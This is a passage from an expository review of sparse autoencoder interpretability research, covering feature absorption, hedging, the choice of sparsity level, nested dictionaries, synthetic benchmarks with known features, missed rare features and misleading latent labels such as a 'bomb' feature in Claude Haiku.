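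Looking for sparse connections in an existing model takes fewer resources than training a sparse one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones. This creates a set of intermediate units, each with few incoming and outgoing connections. On models of up to 27 billion parameters, the method generally needed fewer units and connections than the alternatives to reproduce a behaviour, and less than 1 percent of the data used to train the alternatives. Compact circuits therefore don't require a model trained to be sparse. The main comparison again counts units and connections, so it provides little evidence about how many of the units have a clear meaning.

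## The first-letter feature and how a sparsity penalty distorts what is found

Unlike sparse training, which changes the network itself, a sparse autoencoder changes only the description of the network. That description can become sparser while its latents become less accurate. First letters are a good test for this because anyone can tell whether a token begins with S.

### A latent with exceptions

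In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B that had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters, then gave a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the new word, then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

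In one layer-3 autoencoder with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of correct cases on which it fires.) But it doesn't fire on "short"; latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Latent 1085 points only slightly in the probe's "starts with S" direction, with about a fifth of latent 6510's overlap, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction to the reconstruction.

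The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for S over other letters fell. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore used the information that "short" starts with S, but the autoencoder had moved that information into the latent for that word. The researchers call this feature absorption.

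Absorption is easy to miss when naming a latent. The strongest examples for latent 6510 all start with S, and a scoring test would miss the exception, "short", unless one of its few passages contained that word.

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter the probe recognised even though none of the main latents for that letter fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and affected the answer much more than any other. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later reported a rate of 0.49 for a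 standard type of autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

The original measure probably understates the problem. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working in later layers, because the model has already copied the letter information to the position where it answers.

### Why the penalty rewards exceptions

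Suppose a general feature is present on 5 percent of tokens and a special case of it on 1 percent. If each has its own accurate latent, both fire on the special case, and the average number of active latents is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 per token. If instead the general latent does not fire on the special case, and the general feature's direction is added to the special latent's, the average falls to 0.05 and the reconstruction is equally good.

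The penalty on latent values creates the same incentive, as Chanin and colleagues proved. Let $f_1$ be the general feature's direction and $f_2$ the special one's, at right angles and both of length one. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on $f_1$ alone | Value on $f_1 + f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ | 1 | 1 − δ |
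| Special | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | 0 | 1 |

When both features are present, the decoder adds $(1-\delta)f_1$ to $f_2 + \delta f_1$, which gives exactly $f_1 + f_2$ for every δ. With the frequencies above, the expected sum of latent values is 0.06 − 0.01δ, so full absorption has the lowest sparsity penalty.

In the proof, the special latent's decoder direction grows longer as δ increases. Many autoencoders require directions of length one, so under full absorption the latent would need an activation of √2. The expected sum would then be about 0.054, still less than 0.06.

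The earlier calculation in which the penalty favoured the true axes assumed independent features. In a toy model with four independent features, an autoencoder recovered all four. Absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with a more general one. It was weaker but still present when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. Autoencoders that keep only the largest latents have the same problem without any penalty, because turning off one latent lets them keep another.

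### Splitting and combined features

Sometimes the general latent disappears altogether and more specific ones replace it, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L", and the two together are easy to understand. But if the network uses "punctuation mark" as a single concept, the larger dictionary has no single latent for it.

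The penalty can also favour merging features that have nothing to do with each other. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. If all nine combinations are equally common, two dictionaries can describe every object:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active latents per object | Firing frequency of each latent |
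|---|---|---|---|
| Separate colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Combinations, such as "red triangle" | 9 | 1 | 1/9 |

The second dictionary is sparser in both senses, and its latents are just as easy to name. Someone looking for rare latents with clear names would therefore choose the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. A combination cannot be more common than its parts, so a preference for rare latents tends to favour descriptions that are too specific.

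To look for combined features in a language model, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E part is what one would expect if the Einstein latent had absorbed a first-letter feature.

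In a test, a language model read descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries consist partly of combinations of the latents in smaller ones.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. It is also trained to be sparse, so the parts it finds may be distorted in the same way. One of the parts it found for the Android operating system latent was Californian cities. The experiment shows that many latents can be split further, but not that the network uses the smaller parts.

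Small dictionaries also have a drawback, because they miss features. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768, one at a time. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction. This group contained 657 of the 1,536, including one for the phrase "make sure". They concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

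### Too few latents

Small dictionaries also distort the features they do contain. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied an autoencoder with one latent on data with two features. In one case, $f_1$ occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with $f_2$ on another 10 percent, and $f_2$ never occurs alone. If the latent's direction is exactly $f_1$, the reconstruction loses $f_2$ whenever it occurs, and the average squared error is 0.10. The direction with the lowest error, 0.07, also includes $f_2$, at about 0.3 times the weight of $f_1$.

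The researchers call this hedging. Unlike absorption, it comes from the reconstruction error, and it requires only that features are correlated. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help in the case above, because including some of $f_2$ doesn't make the latent fire more often.

Researchers tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing to train it. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones took over, the old latents should shift along the new ones' directions. They shifted much more in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but the effect was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging, but it also creates more opportunities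 for absorption.

### Too few active latents

Even with enough latents, an autoencoder can have the same problem if too few of them may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy model with 50 correlated features, of which 11 are active on average. They trained autoencoders with 50 latents at three values of L0:

| L0 in training | What the autoencoder learned |
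|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed correlated features, with the most damage to the common ones |
| 11 | The true features |
| 18 | Some latents mixed features, but many were correct |

At an L0 of 5, the wrong dictionary had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to the same number of active latents. Researchers often compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and here that comparison would have led them to choose the wrong dictionary.

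Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. In a smaller toy model, lowering L0 from its true value of 2 to 1.8 was enough to make an autoencoder lose the correct features. In the 50-feature model, an autoencoder learned the true features when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but still had many wrong latents when L0 was raised from 2 to 11.

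Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so the researchers looked for a sign of it in the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain pieces of the same features should point in more similar directions, and in the toy model the overlap was smallest at the true L0. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in both models the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, small sets of latents were also best at detecting known properties of text when L0 was near 200.

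Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse. The evidence that very low values cause damage is stronger than the evidence that 200 is correct. In one layer of Gemma, the overlap barely changed across a wide range of higher L0 values, and they recommend their measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong. They also suspect that no single L0 suits every latent, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

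Smith and colleagues found that interpretability scores, weighted by firing frequency, mostly fell as L0 rose. But the L0 that gives the best scores may be too low to recover the right features.

### Is a sparser description a simpler one?

One argument for sparsity is that a description with fewer parts is simpler. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, tested this idea by counting the bits needed to send a description to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the sender has to say which of the *D* latents it is, which takes about $\log_2 D$ bits, and give its value, which takes *B* bits. The total is at most about

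$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

Naming 20 active latents from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 20 × 14 = 280 bits, while naming 15 from a dictionary of 1,048,576 takes 15 × 20 = 300, so the sparser description needs more bits for naming. Each description must also include the latents' values. The two are equally long at 4 bits per value, but at 7 bits the sparser one is shorter, with a total of 405 bits rather than 420. Whether the sparser description is shorter therefore depends on how much larger its dictionary is and how precisely the values have to be stated.

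Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, and get 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. They give 13,993 bits for this, apparently because they multiplied the two costs in the formula instead of adding them. The sum is about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the autoencoder's description. (The comparison flatters the autoencoder somewhat, since it loses 7 percent of the variance.)

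The same reasoning gives a rule for when to combine features. Suppose features A and B are each present 10 percent of the time. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has the lower L0, because only one latent fires when both features are present. To compare description lengths, we can add up the entropy of each latent, the average number of bits needed to say whether it is on:

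| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

In this example, a combined latent shortens the description only when A and B occur together often enough. But combining independent features can also shorten it. For the three colours and three shapes, describing an object takes about 5.5 bits with the six separate latents and about 4.5 with the nine combined ones. They differ because this method counts the bits for each latent separately, ignoring the fact that an object has exactly one colour and one shape. A code that used this fact would need about 3.2 bits with either dictionary.

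Minimizing description length doesn't prevent absorption either. In the example with frequencies of 5 and 1 percent, the faithful pair of latents takes 0.367 bits per token and the absorbing pair 0.323, so the description with exceptions is again shorter. The faithful description is shorter only if the code uses the hierarchy, as Ayonrinde and colleagues propose for "animal" and "bird". The sender first says whether the general feature is on and, only if it is, whether the special one is on too. This takes 0.322 bits, slightly less than the absorbing pair.

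A short description can still be hard to understand, so they add a second requirement, which they call independent additivity. If *e*(*z*) is the explanation of a set of latent values, then

$$e(z_1 + z_2 + \dots) \approx e(z_1) + e(z_2) + \dots$$

The requirement is that a reader can understand each latent separately and combine the results, much like the decomposability that Elhage and colleagues described in networks. A standard decoder meets this requirement for vectors, because each latent adds its own direction regardless of the other latents. But absorption can violate it for the labels people attach to latents. When the "starts with S" latent is inactive, a reader can't conclude that the token starts with another letter without also checking the latent for "short" and any others that have absorbed the feature.

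The researchers tested their criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned nearly whole digits, and the least sparse learned small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share. The result is appealing, but it rests on how the features look in a simple dataset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that the method can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because it only compares autoencoders that reconstruct about equally well.

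### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Training minimises the sum of all five reconstruction errors. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is not. If the "starts with S" latent fails to activate on "short", that group's error now increases. This discourages later latents from taking over the general latent's role, though they can still add detail.

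For autoencoders with an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Measure | Standard autoencoder | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,000 latents had one for female words that didn't fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE kept a general latent without such gaps alongside the specific ones, but took about 50 percent longer to train.

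The two types had similar automated interpretability scores despite the tenfold difference in absorption, so a high score is evidently weak evidence that a latent fires everywhere its label suggests. Matryoshka SAEs did better on tests that remove the latents for one concept and check that other concepts are unaffected. But these tests have problems too. Shi and colleagues cite an audit in which a dictionary with exactly correct values ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on such measures.

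Nesting also makes hedging worse, because each inner group is effectively a small dictionary. Chanin and colleagues observed in their hedging study that hedging adds some of the special feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They gave the inner groups less weight in training so that the two effects would partly cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three special cases, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group recovered the features almost perfectly.

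On Gemma 2 2B, the best overall setting gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This setting did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on several tests, including those for feature splitting and the detection of known properties. One test of removing unwanted correlations favoured heavier inner weights, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also showed that a single weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature, because the right balance depends on how often the features occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting also doesn't ensure that separate training runs find the same features.

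## Synthetic data with known features, and the rare features that are missed

A rare feature may be easy to name once an autoencoder has a latent for it, but some rare features never get one. Nobody can count the features an autoencoder misses in a language model, because no complete list of the model's features exists. Researchers can count them in synthetic data, where they choose the features and add up the active ones to make activation vectors. They then train an autoencoder on those vectors and check which features it recovers.

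### An experiment with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Features were active independently of one another, with an average of 20 per vector. Earlier synthetic tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes recovery easier. The researchers gave the autoencoders 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data.

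They tested four types of autoencoder. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents per vector. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between vectors. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets smaller values to zero. The Matryoshka SAE uses nested dictionaries.

When all features were equally common, each active in one vector in 160, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the failures came from how the other types learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

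The three unsuccessful types still explained about 67 percent of the variance, which was possible because there were 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. Even if the directions are random, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it and accounts for 12 percent of its squared length. Twenty well-chosen directions can account for most of the squared length, even if none of them is a true feature.

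The researchers then varied the features' frequencies from one vector in 16 to one in 316,000, to imitate the long tail of rare latents in language models. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more of the moderately frequent features but missed some of the most common ones.

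### Why reconstruction error favours common features

Training minimises the average error over all inputs, and leaving a feature out of the dictionary raises the error only on inputs that contain it. For features of equal strength, a latent therefore reduces the average error roughly in proportion to how often its feature occurs. In this experiment, a latent for the most common feature reduces the average error about 20,000 times as much as a latent for the rarest.

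The distribution of frequencies also determines how much of the total activity each group of features contributes:

| Features | Frequency | Share of all activity |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent 8% | 1 in 16 to 1 in 35 | 55% |
| Next 42% | 1 in 35 to 1 in 2,200 | 45% |
| Rarest 50% | 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 316,000 | 0.7% |

An autoencoder could miss the rarest half of the features and lose less than 1 percent of the variance, so a researcher who looked only at explained variance would not notice. Training also provides few examples of these features, since the rarest appears about three times in a million vectors. Rarity therefore makes a latent easier to name, because its examples are more informative, but it also makes the autoencoder less likely to learn that latent.

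### A larger and more structured test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, designed synthetic data that resemble language more closely. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Feature frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do, and range from 40 percent to one in 2,000. Two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. Random correlations also link features. They recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably also has more features than any autoencoder has latents.

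They trained five types of autoencoder and treated each latent as a detector for the true feature it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was linearly readable from the vectors, but no autoencoder extracted all of it. Raising L0 made latents detect more occurrences of their features but also fire more often when those features were absent.

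The Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor latents. Matching Pursuit selects latents one at a time by finding the direction that best fits the vector, subtracting that direction's contribution, and repeating on what is left. This is more flexible than an ordinary encoder, which computes all latents in one step. Klindt and colleagues had reported that more complex encoders improve recovery.

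To see why that didn't happen here, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and most types of sparse autoencoder then explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its latents matched the true features less well. It apparently used accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction. A toy model with five features has few such overlaps. In a language model, researchers can't adjust the overlap or compare latents with the true features.

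These data don't show which type of autoencoder is best. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their four types on them, TopK again did best and the Matryoshka SAE did worst. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested plain TopK, and the two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery.

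### Checking standard tests against known answers

Known features also allow researchers to check the tests themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data and ranked them by how closely their directions matched the true features. He compared this ranking with the results of three tests from SAEBench:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a known property on a few latents and measures its accuracy.
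- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one category and checks that classifiers for related categories still work.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data in which two properties always occur together. It removes the latents for the unwanted property and measures how much the classifier improves.

The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the true quality of the directions, with the number of latents the test used or removed in brackets.

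| Test | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 (1) | 0.76 (4) | 0.49 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10) | 0.46 (100) | 0.60 (500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |

TPP scores were unrelated to autoencoder quality at the usual setting of 10 latents. The test did better on features too rare for these small dictionaries to be expected to cover, which suggests that it was measuring something else. SCR gave higher scores to worse autoencoders when it removed many latents. Even at 10, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained ones, which is the result that Shi and colleagues cite. Chanin recommends against using either test. Sparse probing was more reliable, but its scores neared the maximum with only a few latents. With 16, nearly every autoencoder was over 99 percent accurate, although their average similarity to the true features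 ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Automated interpretability scores require text, so Chanin examined them on a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. He shuffled the decoder so that each latent fired on the same tokens but had another latent's direction. The average score stayed at 0.79. An autoencoder with random weights and a similar L0 scored 0.69, about what a judge would get for a rare latent by always answering "none". The score is therefore no evidence that a latent's direction is correct. The shuffle did lower the score on a test that uses latents to change the model's answers about facts, from 0.70 to 0.29.

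### Which concepts get a latent in a real model

Without a list of true features, researchers can start from a list of concepts and look for matching latents. Templeton and colleagues did this for their dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model each concept and had it describe the five most active latents. A human rater then judged whether any description singled out that concept.

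The more common a concept was in the training data, the more likely it was to have its own latent, and larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents but only about 12 million live ones, so its threshold was just under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data must grow in proportion too.

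The number of live latents is uncertain because the researchers counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires only on a concept found once in 12 million tokens has about a 43 percent chance of not firing in that sample.

The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found dictionary latents for only about 60 percent of them. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. In their example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Latents may be missing because the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of a rare concept, or because the model never learned a distinct feature for it. The researchers couldn't separate these two explanations because the autoencoders' training data closely resembled the model's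 own.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained autoencoders on CLIP's representations of bird photographs and matched groups of up to three latents to human annotations. Very few of the photographs show birds with purple underparts. None of the four images that most strongly activated the latents matched to "purple underparts" showed a bird with them. The researchers concluded that there were too few examples for the autoencoders to learn a dedicated latent.

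The size of the dictionary may also have contributed. It had 256 latents, of which 32 were active per image, so the average latent fired on an eighth of the images, which leaves little room for rare features. On average across the annotated properties, supervised linear probes did much better than the latents, so CLIP's vectors contain information that the latents miss. But this average doesn't establish that CLIP represents purple underparts.

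### Dictionaries for rare subjects

Researchers can specialise a dictionary in one subject instead of enlarging it until it covers everything. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, continued training an existing autoencoder on text about a chosen subject, where concepts that are rare in general text occur more often. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from research papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general collection of web text. They then trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents for the model Gemma 2B on the retrieved text.

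To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each latent promoted most and checked which tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare tokens than one trained further on general text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. This evidence is indirect, because a latent can promote a rare word without firing whenever the corresponding concept appears.

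In a practical test, the researchers used a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. They removed latents that carried gender information and report that, with specialised dictionaries, accuracy rose 12.5 percent for the group on which the classifier did worst.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective to give badly reconstructed inputs more weight. If $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on input *i* and there are *N* inputs, the new loss is

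$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right).$$

When *t* is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when *t* is very large, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The ordinary average gives each input 1 percent of the weight, while *t* = 1 gives the badly reconstructed input about 36 percent. If its loss is high because it contains a rare concept, training now strongly favors learning that concept. But the formula gives the same weight to an input that is equally hard to reconstruct for another reason, such as corrupted text.

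The researchers found that this objective improved the detection of rare concepts but made control over individual concepts somewhat less precise. Specialisation also requires choosing a subject in advance, so it is less useful for finding rare features that nobody has thought to look for.

### How far the synthetic results carry over

Both synthetic studies present their data as an easy case. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features are unrealistically independent, but expect a more realistic setting to be harder.

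However, their data may be harder than a language model's activations in one respect, because the features are more crowded. The compressed-sensing estimate of the dimensions needed, *k* log(*d*/*k*) without the constant, is about 102 for their data, which have 100 dimensions, and about 210 for SynthSAEBench, which has 768. The features in their data also overlap more. A typical one has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that 0.15 is about what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Autoencoders that recover almost nothing from such crowded data may therefore do better on a real network.

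Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded only because their data were simplified. On real activations, TopK dictionaries with some parts fixed at random values scored nearly as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. But if those tests can't distinguish correct features from incorrect ones, this result doesn't show that TopK fails to find real features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that some real features may not be single directions, that the correlations and trees in SynthSAEBench are simplifications, and that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap. They also warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. The benchmark's rarest features are active about once in 2,000 inputs, so results on it provide little evidence about concepts that occur once in a million tokens. Chanin adds that a test that works on synthetic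 data could still have undetected biases on a language model.

Rare features are the most likely to be missing in both the synthetic and real results, but the two sets of results suggest different remedies. The pattern Templeton and colleagues found suggests using more latents. The autoencoders in the 3,200-feature experiment already had one latent for every feature and still missed most of the rare ones. If that also happens in language models, larger dictionaries won't be enough unless training gives rare features more weight.

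## The bomb feature, random dictionaries and labels that mislead

Even when a rare feature has its own latent, a readable label can mislead in two ways. The latent can fire on more or less than the label covers. The label can also fit the latent well but describe a pattern in the text that the network never learned. A high interpretability score doesn't rule out either problem.

### A feature that seemed to be about making bombs

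In its April 2025 update, Anthropic described a feature whose published examples were misleading. Its researchers had used a transcoder to study how Claude Haiku responds to dangerous requests, and had published each feature's strongest examples from an open dataset. This feature's examples suggested that it responds to requests to make a bomb. But the researchers had seen examples from a different dataset and had grouped the feature under the broader label "bomb".

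To show that the published examples were misleading, they wrote short texts of their own and compared the feature's activation on each with its activation on the strongest published example:

| Text | Activation relative to the strongest published example |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bombayrocks" | 114.9% |
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 113.5% |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6% |
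| A fire emoji followed by a bomb emoji | 96.3% |
| Python code that defines a class called "Bomb" | 90.2% |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |

The feature fired more strongly on the username than on the request for instructions. Neither meaning nor spelling alone explains when it fires, because Bombay has nothing to do with bombs and an emoji has no letters.

The displayed examples for a second feature also suggested bomb-making, but the feature responded to harmful requests more generally. Its activation reached 88.5 percent of the level on its strongest published example for a search for a PDF of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, 68.2 percent for "How to make a bomb" and 67.6 percent for a question about chemical weapons. No short text matched the published example, but a longer one that combined a violent political group, the *Cookbook* and bomb-building reached 110.3 percent.

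The researchers chose these texts by hand, so the texts can't be used to estimate how often each feature fires on usernames or code in ordinary use. They show, however, that "requests to make a bomb" is too narrow a label for either feature. An automated score based on the same open dataset could easily miss this. If 49 of every 50 mentions of bombs in a dataset concern making them, the narrow label fails on only one in 50.

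### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Four years earlier, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google had documented the same problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied a language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and looked for the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in its last layer.

In a dataset of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone using only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a confident label.

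To find out how common this was, the researchers looked at sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions and 14 percent of the random sets. A readable pattern was therefore no evidence that a direction had a special role in the network. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

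Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from one dataset to another. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and resemble each other whatever the direction stands for. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

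Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. For 1.9 percent of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths in all four datasets. If the fifths were in random order, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million. The researchers therefore recommend testing a label on several datasets before trusting it.

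### Why rare features are especially exposed

BERT's neurons have some value for every sentence, so the ten sentences with the highest values are a tiny and unusual part of what a neuron responds to. For a latent that rarely fires, a researcher can often look at every firing in a sample. This avoids mistaking the extreme examples for the full range, but the sample may still be too narrow.

A few examples of a rare feature can make coincidence unlikely, but they don't show how broad the feature is. If a feature activates on three requests to make bombs, that is strong evidence that it has something to do with bombs. But it could be a feature for bomb-making requests, for questions about bombs, or for any text containing "bomb". All three kinds of text are rare, and the examples fit each description equally well.

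Suppose a fifth of a latent's firings are on a second kind of text. A sample of twenty independent examples would miss it about 1 percent of the time, while a sample of five would miss it 33 percent of the time. A latent that fires on one token in a million fires about ten times in a sample of 10 million tokens. Rare words tend to recur within a document, so those ten firings may come from only two or three documents. If they come from two documents, each about a single subject, the chance of missing the second kind of text is 64 percent.

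Rarity also makes a label harder to test. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so it can't test the label. Standard tests add a few passages that activate the latent. But if the latent fires more strongly on Socrates, those passages may all be about him, and the label "Socrates" would pass even though it omits Los Angeles.

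### Does the latent fire on new texts that fit?

A label can also be too broad, covering text on which the latent doesn't fire. The automated score rarely detects this, because the inactive passages in the test are mostly random and seldom fit the label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for it directly. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, but no label, and had it write ten similar passages. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of these new passages on which it fires.

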